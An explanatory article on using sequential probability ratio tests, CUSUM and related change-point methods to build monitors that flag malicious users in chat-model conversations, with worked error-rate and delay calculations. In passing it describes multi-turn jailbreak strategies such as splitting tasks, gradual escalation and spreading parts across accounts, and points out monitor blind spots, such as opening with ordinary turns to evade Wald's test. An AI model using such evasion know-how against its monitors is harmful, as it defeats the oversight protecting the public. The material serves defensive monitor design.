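# Detecting malicious intent in a conversation with sequential tests and change-point methods

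## What is a conversation monitor trying to detect?

A conversation monitor is a program that reads the exchange between a user and a chat model as it happens, and raises an alarm if the user appears to be working towards something harmful. Companies that offer chat models run such monitors as a second safeguard, in addition to training the model to refuse harmful requests. An alarm may hold back a reply, end the conversation or send it to a human reviewer. The monitor has to decide on partial evidence, and waiting for more messages makes its decision more accurate but may let the user get harmful help in the meantime. Statisticians have long studied decisions of this kind, at first for factory quality control, and two of their methods could be used here. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) chooses between two hypotheses as data arrive, and the cumulative sum test (CUSUM) detects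 a change in a stream of data. Whether either suits a conversation depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

Suppose a user asks a chat model which summer weeks families in a small town tend to go away. The user then asks for a list of signs that a house is empty, for a neighbourhood-watch leaflet. Next, the user asks which old window locks a homeowner should replace first, and then how long the police usually take to reach an outlying road at night. People make each of these requests every day for good reasons, but when one person makes all four in this order within fifteen minutes, the requests look like preparation for a burglary.

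That dialogue has four turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. A classifier can give each turn a risk score, which is higher the more likely misuse is. A turn-level classifier judges one message or exchange without the earlier ones, and would probably score all four turns low. A conversation-level classifier judges everything so far as a whole. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) defines this classifier's score as the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules), given all the text so far. The alarm goes off the first time this probability reaches a threshold. Anthropic, the company behind the chat model Claude, has had a conversation-level check in live use since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*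 (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the check, in which Claude receives a short instruction after each reply to assess the safety of the conversation.

### How misuse spreads over several turns

Hu and colleagues sorted the 48,339 jailbreak conversations in their training set by strategy. In about half, the user presents the request as something respectable, such as scholarship or fiction, and only the conversation's overall direction reveals the purpose. In just under a third, each request goes a little further than the last, sometimes from a wholly innocent start. In roughly a tenth, the user keeps rephrasing a refused request until the model complies. About 4% split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, as the burglary dialogue does. A smaller group contains a single harmful turn in an otherwise ordinary conversation. These shares reflect how the researchers assembled their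 data, and real traffic may be quite different.

An attacker can also split a harmful task across several conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that looked for cyberattacks by AI agents, one session at a time. It caught essentially every attack in which the task was split within a single session, but only about a fifth of those in which the parts were spread over several user accounts. A sequential test on one conversation has the same limitation.

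Checks that judge one turn of a conversation at a time often do badly, though how badly depends on the attack and the threshold. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) on each turn of about ten thousand dialogues, and counted a dialogue as caught if any turn was flagged. The guards caught between 9% and 63% of the unsafe dialogues in SafeDialBench, a benchmark in Chinese and English, and between 6% and 58% of the attacks in a second benchmark, SafeMTData. Some of these misses came from strict thresholds. On the English dialogues, the guard ShieldGemma caught fewer than one in ten of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on only 0.2% of the safe ones. Yet its scores ranked an unsafe dialogue above a safe one about 90% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

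A cleaner comparison keeps the model fixed and changes what it reads. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, did this with simulated AI agents whose users had split harmful tasks into innocuous requests. With false alarms capped at 10%, a monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful cases. The same model caught 94% when it also read the full history, and 96% when it was asked about the combined purpose of the tasks. History helped a good deal, but the latest message alone was enough to catch most cases. One language model wrote all the agents' messages in this benchmark, and human attackers may show fewer signs of their intent.

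The kind of attack matters at least as much. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied two defences designed for single prompts afresh at every turn. Both held the success rate of Tempest, an automated attack that explores many branches of a conversation, below 7%. But X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the attack together, still succeeded 64% to 86% of the time on one of the two target models. The paper's own defence, which carries risk forward from turn to turn, refused at the first turn in only 18% of X-Teaming attacks on that model and 29% on the other. It caught nearly all of them by the third turn, so the evidence it needed was usually missing at the start but appeared soon after.

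Giving a classifier the whole dialogue is not enough to stop multi-turn attacks. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested five existing moderation models that read full dialogues and attached a warning to the user's message when they detected a risk. The average success rate of three multi-turn attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 83% to between 66% and 79%, depending on the moderator. GPT-4.1 could ignore the warnings, so the moderators may have detected more attacks than these figures suggest.

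### A malicious user, a changed conversation, sufficient replies

Research on these monitors uses the word "detect" for three different targets, and papers often merge them.

A monitor may be trying to detect a *malicious user*, someone who has had a harmful purpose since the first turn. It must then decide whether the user has been benign throughout the conversation or malicious throughout, and every turn is evidence for that decision. This calls for a sequential hypothesis test, since the monitor can stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

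A monitor may instead be looking for a *changed conversation*, one that begins as ordinary use and changes partway. The change-point is the unknown turn from which the observations follow a different distribution. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as raising the alarm as soon as possible after the change-point while keeping false alarms below a limit. A plain hypothesis test fits this case poorly because it would count ten innocent turns at the start as evidence of a benign user, and the later turns would have to outweigh them before the test raised an alarm.

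The remaining target is *sufficient replies*, the moment at which the model's answers, taken together, would enable the harm. The replies matter as much as the user here, because a malicious user whom the model always refuses never reaches that moment. The monitor needs a stopping rule, which decides at each turn, from the text so far, whether to intervene or let the conversation continue. *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) poses the problem in this form and calls the moment the closure turn. The closure turn can differ from the compliance point, the first turn at which a reply is itself harmful, because several harmless replies can together enable the harm. *SafeDream* (2026) uses the compliance point as the reference for measuring how early an alarm comes.

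Which monitors look good depends on what they are meant to detect. In each harmful case, Pramod and colleagues marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the user's goal. The monitor that caught 94% of the cases placed its first flag inside that window in only 43% of them, even at the threshold that was best for this measure. Nearly all the first flags outside the window came too early. Early flags hardly matter to someone who wants to find malicious users, but they matter a lot to someone who has to decide when to interrupt.

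Pramod and colleagues also built copies of the harmful cases in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. They count those flags as false alarms because no harm followed, but the user in each copy is as malicious as in the original, so the same flags would be correct if the goal were to detect malicious users.

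Benchmarks also differ in which conversations they count as positive. According to Li and colleagues, SafeDialBench counts a dialogue as positive if one of the model's replies breaks the safety rules. SafeMTData counts every conversation that a particular attack method produced, including those that end in a refusal. Hu and colleagues warn that some datasets label attempts and others only successes. Detection rates from different benchmarks may therefore measure different things.

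None of these labels records intent, which nobody observes. A burglar and a crime novelist could type the four questions about the small town word for word, and no monitor could tell them apart from the text. Researchers work around this by using information that a monitor lacks. Kuo and colleagues, for example, told their annotators the attacker's objective before they judged any turns. In practice, "malicious" means something like "resembling the conversations that somebody labelled malicious", and a statistical guarantee can only apply to those conversations.

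Someone who plans a slow escalation is malicious from the first message but may write like any other user until the sixth. Because a statistical test has only the text to work with, it treats this as a conversation with a change-point at the sixth message, even though the user's intent didn't change there.

### Errors, delay and evidence

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong. If 20 out of 1,000 benign conversations ever set one off, the false alarm rate is 2%, and a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly flag 20,000 of them. Rates per turn can mislead, because a check that wrongly flags 1% of benign turns, independently of one another, flags 18% of benign conversations that last twenty turns. Change detection also has a stricter definition, under which any alarm before the change-point is false (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).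 If a conversation becomes malicious at turn 6, an alarm at turn 3 is false by that definition, though it would count as a success on a benchmark with one label per conversation.

A *miss* is a harmful conversation that ends without an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm in 78 out of 100 harmful conversations misses 22, a miss rate of 22%.

*Detection delay* is the number of turns between the change-point and the alarm. If the change-point is at turn 6 and the alarm is at turn 9, the delay is three turns, which is too long if the replies had given the user enough to cause harm by turn 8.

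The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of an observation as evidence by how many times more probable it is from a malicious user than from a benign one. Suppose a turn-level classifier flags 30% of malicious users' turns and 10% of benign users' turns. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.10 = 3, and an unflagged turn has a ratio of 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The probability that a user is malicious also depends on how common malicious users are. If one user in a thousand is malicious, a single flag raises that probability to only about three in a thousand.

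The *log-likelihood ratio* is the logarithm of that number. With natural logarithms, a flag adds 1.10 and an unflagged turn subtracts 0.25, so two flags and three unflagged turns total about +1.44, or slightly more than 4 to 1 in favour of "malicious". Logarithms let a monitor keep a running total instead of multiplying ratios. Adding single-turn values assumes that the turns are independent once the type of user is fixed, a condition that real conversations don't fully satisfy.

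The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average log-likelihood ratio per turn when the user is malicious, so it measures how fast evidence builds up. For the classifier above it is 0.30 × 1.10 − 0.70 × 0.25, or about 0.15 per turn. When the user is benign, the average is about −0.12. Xie and colleagues call this difference in sign fundamental to constructing change-detection algorithms. It means that the running total tends to fall while the user is benign and to rise once the user turns malicious.

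The size of the divergence determines whether a conversation is long enough for detection to work. Evidence of 100 to 1 corresponds to a total of 4.6, which takes about thirty turns at 0.15 per turn. A sharper classifier that flagged half of malicious turns and 1% of benign ones would gain 1.6 per turn and reach that total in about three turns. The conversations in Hu and colleagues' benchmark have a median length of eight messages, or about four turns. After four turns, the weaker classifier's total would average 0.6.

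## How does the sequential probability ratio test tell a malicious user from a benign one?

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed the sequential probability ratio test in 1943 to judge whether a batch of shells met its specification while testing as few shells as possible, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, a textbook chapter. He published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). The test weighs the evidence after every observation and stops once there is enough to decide, whereas older tests fixed the number of observations in advance. Clear cases therefore need fewer observations than doubtful ones.

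### Adding up evidence between two boundaries

The two hypotheses are that the user is benign throughout and that the user is malicious throughout. Each has to assign a probability to everything the monitor might observe. For a turn-level classifier that either flags a turn or leaves it unflagged (a quiet turn), two numbers are enough: the share of benign turns it flags and the share of malicious turns it flags. The monitor then works like this:

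1. Start a sum at zero.
2. After each turn, add the log-likelihood ratio of the result, which is positive for a flag and negative for a quiet turn.
3. If the sum has reached the upper boundary A, stop and raise the alarm.
4. If the sum has fallen to the lower boundary B, stop and accept the user as benign.
5. Otherwise, wait for the next turn.

Wald's boundaries depend only on the error rates that the provider will tolerate, a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β:

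A = ln((1 − β)/α) and B = ln(β/(1 − α))

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) gives a short derivation of the thresholds. When the sum reaches A, the turns so far are at least e^A times as probable from a malicious user as from a benign one. Because this is true of every sequence of turns that ends in an alarm, a malicious user's chance of setting off the alarm, 1 − β, is at least e^A times a benign user's chance, α. So e^A can be at most (1 − β)/α, and Wald sets it equal to that limit. The same reasoning gives B.

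The quality of the classifier appears in neither formula. A poor classifier gets the same boundaries as a good one but takes longer to reach them. Wald's identity tells us how long: the average sum at the end equals the average number of turns multiplied by the average gain per turn. A malicious user's sum ends near A with probability 1 − β and near B with probability β, which gives

average number of turns ≈ ((1 − β)A + βB)/D

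where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average gain per turn when the user is malicious.

### Eighteen turns, or three

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of a benign user's turns and 30% of a malicious user's. A flag is six times as likely to come from a malicious user's turn as from a benign user's, so it adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the running sum. An unflagged turn has a probability of 0.70 for a malicious user and 0.95 for a benign one, so it subtracts 0.31. On average, the sum rises by 0.32 per turn for a malicious user and falls by 0.20 for a benign one.

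Suppose the provider accepts a false alarm in one benign conversation out of 1,000 and a miss in one malicious conversation out of ten, so that α = 0.001 and β = 0.1. The test then flags the user if the sum reaches 6.80 and clears them if it falls to −2.30. A malicious user's sum ends at 0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 5.89 on average. Since it rises by an average of 0.32 per turn, the test takes about 18 turns to reach a decision. For a benign user, it takes about 11 turns.

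Attacks in the benchmarks are much shorter. *SafeDream* reports that those in SafeMTData last about 8.7 turns, and the typical conversation in Hu and colleagues' benchmark is shorter still. In a five-turn attack, the test can raise an alarm only if the classifier flags at least four of the five turns, which happens with 3% of malicious users. The test does much better with a more accurate classifier. The table compares the classifier above with one that flags 80% of malicious turns and still only 5% of benign ones.

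| | Flags 30% of malicious turns | Flags 80% of malicious turns |
|---|---|---|
| A flag adds | 1.79 | 2.77 |
| A quiet turn subtracts | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| Average gain per turn, malicious user | 0.32 | 1.91 |
| Average turns to a decision, by the formula | 18 | 3 |
| Average turns to a decision, calculated exactly | about 21 | about 4 |
| Malicious users caught within five turns | 3% | 76% |

The exact figures are higher because the formula ignores overshoot. The sum moves in jumps, so it usually lands beyond a boundary instead of on it.

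Early turns may carry even less evidence than the weaker classifier supplies. *PsychoPass* (2026) cut 2,926 conversations to six turns each and tried to detect jailbreaks from how a language model's representation of the text changes as the conversation proceeds. Using the first four turns, the method scored a jailbreak above a benign conversation about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flags from the 30% classifier over four turns would rank the jailbreak higher 81% of the time, counting ties as half.

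Wald's test has worked on short sequences where the signal was strong. Jung and colleagues used it to find port scanners, programs that try one network address after another in search of vulnerable machines. A scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of its attempts fail. They assumed that 80% of a scanner's attempts fail, compared with 20% of a legitimate visitor's. With both error rates set at 1%, the expected number of attempts before a decision on a scanner is 5.4. It rises to 11.8 if only 60% of the scanner's attempts fail.

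In a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories, the test caught all 129 scanners that the existing system had found, after about four attempts on average. At the larger laboratory it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 benign computers, close to the intended 1%. These results somewhat overstate the test's accuracy. The researchers had no independent record of which computers were benign, so they sorted many of them by their share of failed connections, the same signal that the test uses. They also left out computers that had contacted fewer than four addresses, because the test needs at least four observations to decide, but a chat provider can't leave out short conversations.

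### What the optimality theorem promises

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, among all tests whose false alarm and miss rates are no higher than the SPRT's, the SPRT needs the fewest turns on average, both when the user is malicious and when the user is benign. In the example, a test with a fixed number of turns would need 37 to meet the same error limits.

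The theorem concerns the average time to a decision when the test can run for as long as it needs. It doesn't show that the test catches the most malicious users by a deadline. If every conversation lasted exactly five turns, a rule that raised the alarm at the third flag would catch 16% of malicious users with a false alarm rate of 0.12%. The SPRT would catch 3%, because it reserves some of its allowed false alarms for later turns, which these conversations would not have.

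Because of overshoot, the SPRT's actual error rates differ from the α and β used in Wald's boundary formulas, and the test is optimal for the actual rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the formulas guarantee only that the two actual rates add up to no more than α + β, not that each stays within its own target. A provider that wants to guarantee each rate separately can use the slightly wider boundaries ln(1/α) and ln β. In the example, the actual false-alarm rate happens to be below its target, at about 0.05% of benign users instead of 0.1%.

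A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes *independent, identically distributed* observations. Every turn from a given type of user must have the same chance of a flag, whatever happened on earlier turns. But people stay on a topic, so flags tend to come in runs, as they might for a novelist working on a murder scene. Suppose the classifier still flags 5% of benign turns overall, but a benign turn that follows a flagged one has a 60% chance of a flag. About 1.1% of benign conversations would then begin with four flags in a row, which is enough for an alarm. That is already eleven times the false alarm rate the provider asked for. TU Berlin's chapter warns that applying the test mechanically to dependent data can push error rates orders of magnitude above their targets.

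The false alarm guarantee can still hold when turns are dependent if the monitor conditions each ratio on the earlier turns. Each ratio then compares the probability of a flag under the two hypotheses, given the conversation so far. If a flag is followed by a second one 70% of the time for malicious users and 60% of the time for benign users, the second flag has a ratio of only 1.17 and adds 0.15 instead of 1.79. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate accurately, and even with accurate estimates the optimality theorem no longer applies.

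### Why accepting a user as benign is dangerous

Eight quiet turns at the start bring the sum to −2.44, below the lower boundary of −2.30, so the test accepts the user as benign and stops. About 6% of malicious users start with eight quiet turns by chance, and they account for roughly two-thirds of the test's misses. An attacker who deliberately opens with eight ordinary questions would probably evade detection every time.

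A lower boundary makes sense for shells because each further test destroys one and the batch doesn't change after it passes. A chat provider saves a little computation by ending its checks early, but the user can still ask for anything in the next message. A smaller β only postpones this problem. With β = 0.001, the test would accept a user after 23 quiet turns instead of eight.

This difficulty arose in network security soon after the port-scan work. In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) wanted to detect computers inside a network soon after a worm infected them. The port-scan detector stopped observing a computer once it had classified it as benign, so it would miss any later infection. Starting a new test after each benign verdict would only partly solve this, because a computer could still become infected midway through a test.

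### A test that never accepts

The simplest remedy is to remove the lower boundary. The one-sided test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α and otherwise continues until the conversation ends. For α = 0.001, the ratio must reach 1,000, so the sum of the log-likelihood ratios must reach 6.91. Statisticians call this a test of *power one* because a malicious user who continued indefinitely would be certain to trigger the alarm, but that guarantee is of little use for conversations that last five turns.

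The false alarm guarantee is much more useful. It comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. In the example, the likelihood ratio starts at 1, and each turn of a benign user multiplies it by 6 with probability 0.05 or by 0.737 with probability 0.95. The average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1, so the ratio does not grow on average while the user is benign. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) compares such a process, called a *test martingale*, to the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds.

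*Ville's inequality* limits the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. To see why, imagine a thousand gamblers who start with one unit each and stop if they reach 1,000. On average, their combined wealth can't grow beyond the 1,000 units they started with, so on average no more than one of them can reach 1,000. In the same way, no more than one benign user in a thousand, on average, will ever drive the likelihood ratio to 1,000, however long the conversations last.

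Ville's inequality limits the probability that a benign user ever triggers a false alarm, which matters because the monitor checks after every turn and the user decides when to leave. If someone instead repeats an ordinary significance test after each new observation and stops at the first significant result, they will get false positives far more often than the stated rate. Ville's inequality also doesn't require the turns to be independent, provided that the likelihood ratios are correct given the earlier turns.

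The higher threshold slightly delays the alarm. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average time to an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the evidence gained per observation. For the 30% classifier that is 6.91/0.32, or about 21 turns, ignoring overshoot. The higher threshold can matter more in a short conversation. Four flags and one quiet turn add up to 6.86, which is enough for an alarm under Wald's boundaries but just short of 6.91, so the share of malicious users caught within five turns falls from 3% to 0.8%.

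Overshoot wastes some of the evidence here too. With the 80% classifier, two flags take the ratio to 256 and a third takes it to 4,096, when 1,000 would have been enough. Fischer and Ramdas's method recovers part of this waste. It discards any excess above the threshold, which lets it increase each observation's ratio as far as the guarantee allows. In simulations with normally distributed data, it needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations, with the largest savings when the signal was strong.

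### E-processes

The likelihood ratio assumes a single description of benign behaviour, such as "5% of turns get a flag", but real benign users differ. If a nurse's questions about overdoses lead to a flag in 10% of turns, the average multiplier is 1.26 instead of 1, and the upper limit on the nurse's chance of ever setting off the alarm rises from 0.1% to about 7%.

An *e-process* extends the guarantee to a range of benign behaviour. It is a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero and whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, for every kind of user the benign hypothesis covers. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. Ville's inequality holds for every e-process, so the alarm threshold is still 1/α. Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process as the smallest wealth across many simultaneous betting games, one against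 each version of the benign hypothesis. The monitor can therefore raise the alarm only when the conversation fits every version badly.

A provider can extend the guarantee to every benign user with a flag rate of up to 10% by calculating the ratio against 10%. This makes detection slower, because a flag then adds only 1.10 and the average gain per turn falls from 0.32 to 0.15. The average wait for an alarm grows from about 21 turns to about 45.

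Uncertainty about the attacker matters much less. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, provided that the monitor sets the weights before it sees the data. A provider that doesn't know whether an attacker will draw flags in 30% or 80% of turns can therefore give equal weight to the e-processes for the two rates. Whichever rate is correct, the logarithm of the combined evidence is at most 0.69 lower than if the provider had known the rate from the start. Making up a difference of 0.69 takes about two turns at the 30% rate and less than half a turn at the 80% rate.

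An e-process guarantees few false alarms, but not detection. For example, a process that always equals 1 is a valid e-process, yet it never raises an alarm. How well an e-process detects malicious users depends on how closely its bets match their behaviour. The false alarm guarantee relies on an accurate account of benign behaviour.

In some applications of sequential tests, the distribution of the data when there is nothing to detect is known from the start. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) tests whether a stream of text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a language model adds as it writes. Under the main scheme it studies, each word or word fragment yields a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the text has no watermark. The watermark's designers know this because they chose the random numbers. A conversation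 monitor has no such known distribution for benign users, so it has to estimate its likelihood ratios from data.

Even with perfect ratios, the one-sided test shares a weakness with Wald's original: quiet turns keep lowering the sum. After twenty of them the sum is −6.1, so the evidence favours "benign" by about 450 to 1. That conclusion is sound if the user's behaviour never changes, but if the user becomes harmful at turn 21, the sum has to climb 13 points to reach the threshold instead of 6.9. This takes eight flags in a row instead of four, or about forty turns at the average rate. CUSUM avoids this extra delay by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative.

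## How does CUSUM detect a conversation that changes partway through?

Ewan Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test in 1954 as a method of factory inspection. An older method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, compares each measurement separately with fixed limits. A turn-level classifier with an alarm threshold works the same way. According to Xie and colleagues, a Shewhart chart gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it can be slow to detect a small change because it doesn't add up the evidence from successive measurements. Page's test adds up this evidence and limits how far a long innocent stretch can count in a user's favour.

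### The quickest-detection problem

The classifier flags the user's turns at the benign rate before the change-point and at the malicious rate from then on. The monitor is given both rates but not the change-point, and there may not be one. It should raise the alarm soon after the change and rarely before it.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of turns before a false alarm when the user never changes. The provider sets a minimum average run length, γ. The probability of ever raising a false alarm would not be a useful measure for an endless stream, because a CUSUM with a fixed threshold is certain to raise one eventually.

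Delay is harder to measure because it depends on when the change comes and on what the user did before it. In general, no single rule is fastest for every change-point. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case, meaning the change-point and earlier turns that make its average delay longest. The best rule keeps this worst average delay as short as possible while its average run length is at least γ.

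### Page's running sum

CUSUM keeps one number, W, which starts at zero. After each turn the monitor updates it:

W = max(0, W + log-likelihood ratio of the turn)

CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. It differs from the one-sided test only in that W cannot fall below zero. The table shows both tests on the same fourteen turns with the 30% classifier, so a flagged turn adds 1.79 and an unflagged turn subtracts 0.31. The user changes at turn 11, and both tests use a threshold of 6.91.

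| Turn | Result | One-sided test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | quiet | −0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | flag | 1.18 | 1.79 |
| 4 | quiet | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| 5 | quiet | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| 6 | quiet | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 7 | quiet | −0.04 | 0.57 |
| 8 | quiet | −0.35 | 0.26 |
| 9 | quiet | −0.65 | 0 |
| 10 | quiet | −0.96 | 0 |
| 11 | flag | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| 12 | flag | 2.63 | 3.58 |
| 13 | flag | 4.42 | 5.38 |
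| 14 | flag | 6.21 | 7.17 (alarm) |

The stray flag at turn 3 raises W to 1.79, and six quiet turns bring it back to zero. Further quiet turns leave it there, so the user can't delay a later alarm by behaving well for longer. When the flags start at turn 11, CUSUM needs four of them to raise an alarm. The one-sided test would need five because its total is 0.96 below zero when they start.

TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes the procedure as a series of one-sided tests, with a new one starting whenever the sum falls to zero. Equivalently, W is the largest total the monitor could get by starting its sum at any turn so far, or zero if every such total is negative. The turn where that largest total starts is CUSUM's estimate of the change-point. In the table, the sum that raises the alarm at turn 14 starts at turn 11, so a human reviewer can start reading there.

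### The shortest worst-case delay

Lorden showed in 1971 that the worst-case delay of Page's CUSUM test approaches the shortest possible as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with an average run length of at least γ. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) notes that this holds for any γ of 1 or more, so it doesn't depend on false alarms being rare. The result assumes that turns are independent, that the monitor has the correct flag rates before and after the change, and that h gives an average run length of exactly γ.

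CUSUM's worst-case delay occurs when a user is malicious from the first turn. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that W starts at zero and never falls below it, so if the change comes later, W is at least as close to the threshold as it was at the start. A provider can therefore measure the worst-case delay by simulating only users who are malicious throughout.

For large γ the delay is approximately

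ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence gained per turn after the change. Suppose the provider wants an average run length of 10,000 turns, so that ln γ is 9.21. The 30% classifier gains 0.32 per turn, which makes the delay about 28 turns. The 80% classifier gains 1.91 per turn, and its delay is about 5. Raising the threshold by one point multiplies the average run length by roughly 2.7. It costs about three more turns of delay with the weaker classifier and half a turn with the stronger one. False alarms are therefore cheap to reduce if the classifier is good.

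A threshold of ln γ guarantees the required run length but is usually higher than necessary. With this threshold, the 30% classifier has an average run length of roughly 100,000 turns instead of 10,000, according to an approximation that allows for overshoot. A threshold of about 6.9 would be enough for 10,000 turns and would cut the delay to about 21 turns, which is still far longer than most of the attacks in the benchmarks.

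The formula also assumes that the attacker's behaviour does not depend on γ. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) show in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that the formula no longer holds when an attacker knows γ and adapts to it.

### Adding a prior on the change-point

Lorden's criterion makes no assumption about when the change comes. Albert Shiryaev, working in Moscow in the early 1960s, had assumed instead that the change-point is random and follows a known distribution. In his model an unchanged user has the same probability ρ of changing at every turn. The monitor tracks p, the probability that the change has already happened, in two steps per turn:

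1. Allow for a change at this turn: q = p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. Update on the classifier's result, whose likelihood ratio is L: the new p is qL / (qL + 1 − q).

The alarm goes off when p reaches a threshold. If that threshold is 1 − α, the probability of an alarm before the change is at most α. Shiryaev proved that if the threshold makes this probability exactly α, no other rule that keeps it at or below α has a shorter average delay.

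The delay is now roughly ln(1/α) / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|), so the prior speeds up detection noticeably only if |ln(1 − ρ)| is a sizeable fraction of D. Suppose one conversation in a thousand turns harmful at some point in its first twenty turns. Then ρ is about 0.00005, and the prior adds almost nothing to the weaker classifier's 0.32 per turn. If ρ were 10%, as it might be for accounts that the provider already suspects, the delay would fall by about a quarter. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that a prior that far outweighs the observations leads to a rule that ignores them and raises the alarm after a fixed number of turns.

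Even a prior too weak to speed up detection translates the threshold into a probability that the user has changed. With ρ at 0.00005, the combined likelihood ratio has to reach about 20,000 before a user is more likely than not to have changed. A provider that sends alarms to human reviewers can use this probability to decide how many wasted reviews it will accept. A prior can also give more weight to the turns when attackers are most likely to become harmful, which might be the second or third.

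Few providers will know ρ. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* describes what happens as it shrinks towards zero: Shiryaev's statistic, suitably rescaled, becomes the *Shiryaev-Roberts statistic*, R. It starts at zero, and the update is

R = (1 + previous R) × L

CUSUM uses only the starting turn that makes the evidence strongest, whereas R adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting turns. Setting R's alarm threshold to γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. On the stream in the table, R is about 6,800 after the fourth flag in a row, and a fifth would take it past a threshold of 10,000. CUSUM's threshold for the same guarantee is 9.21, and it would need a sixth flag to reach it.

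That comparison makes Shiryaev-Roberts look better than it should, because neither guaranteed threshold is exact and CUSUM's is looser. The methods are optimal in different senses. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that Shiryaev-Roberts minimises the sum of the average delays over all possible change-points, for a given average run length. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that this is equivalent to minimising the delay for a change that comes very late in the stream. That criterion suits a sensor that runs for years better than a chat that ends at turn eight.

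### Short conversations

Average run length has a similar drawback. It is an average over a very long stream, so it gives little information about any single conversation. If a monitor raises the alarm at the first turn for half of all users and after 20,000 turns for the rest, its average run length is about 10,000 turns, even though it wrongly flags half the benign users at the first turn.

Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM's time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed at high thresholds. With an average run length of 10,000 turns, a benign conversation of twenty turns therefore has about a 0.2% chance of raising a false alarm.

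A provider can also limit the probability directly. In a conversation of n turns, the probability that CUSUM ever raises a false alarm is at most

n × e^−h

*Covert Block-Activity Information Transmission over Thermal-Loss Bosonic Channels* (2026), a paper on hidden communication, proves this as a lemma. W can reach h only if a one-sided test that started at one of the n turns also reaches h. By Ville's inequality, each test reaches h with probability at most e^−h, so the probability that at least one of the n tests does is at most n·e^−h. Like Ville's inequality, this bound can hold even when turns are dependent.

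For twenty turns and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the bound gives h = ln 20,000, or 9.90. The one-sided test needs a threshold of only 6.91 for the same guarantee. The CUSUM threshold is 3.0 higher because the time of the change is unknown, and this adds about nine turns for the 30% classifier and one and a half for the 80% classifier.

*Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) proves a tighter bound for independent turns. It replaces n with 1 + cn, where c depends on the classifier. For a classifier that either flags a turn or doesn't, c is the difference between the two flag rates. The threshold for twenty turns falls to 8.70 for the 30% classifier (c = 0.25) and to 9.68 for the 80% classifier (c = 0.75).

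In very short conversations, both bounds set the threshold higher than necessary. For five turns and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the simple bound gives a threshold of 8.52 and the tighter bound gives 7.72. The 30% classifier can reach either threshold only by flagging all five turns, which happens to 0.24% of users who are malicious from the start. But with so few turns, it is easy to count every possible sequence of flags. By that count, a threshold of 5.0 wrongly flags only 0.08% of benign users and catches 12% of malicious ones, which is still poor but fifty times the share caught with either bound. For short conversations, a provider should therefore calculate the false alarm rate exactly or measure it on real conversations.

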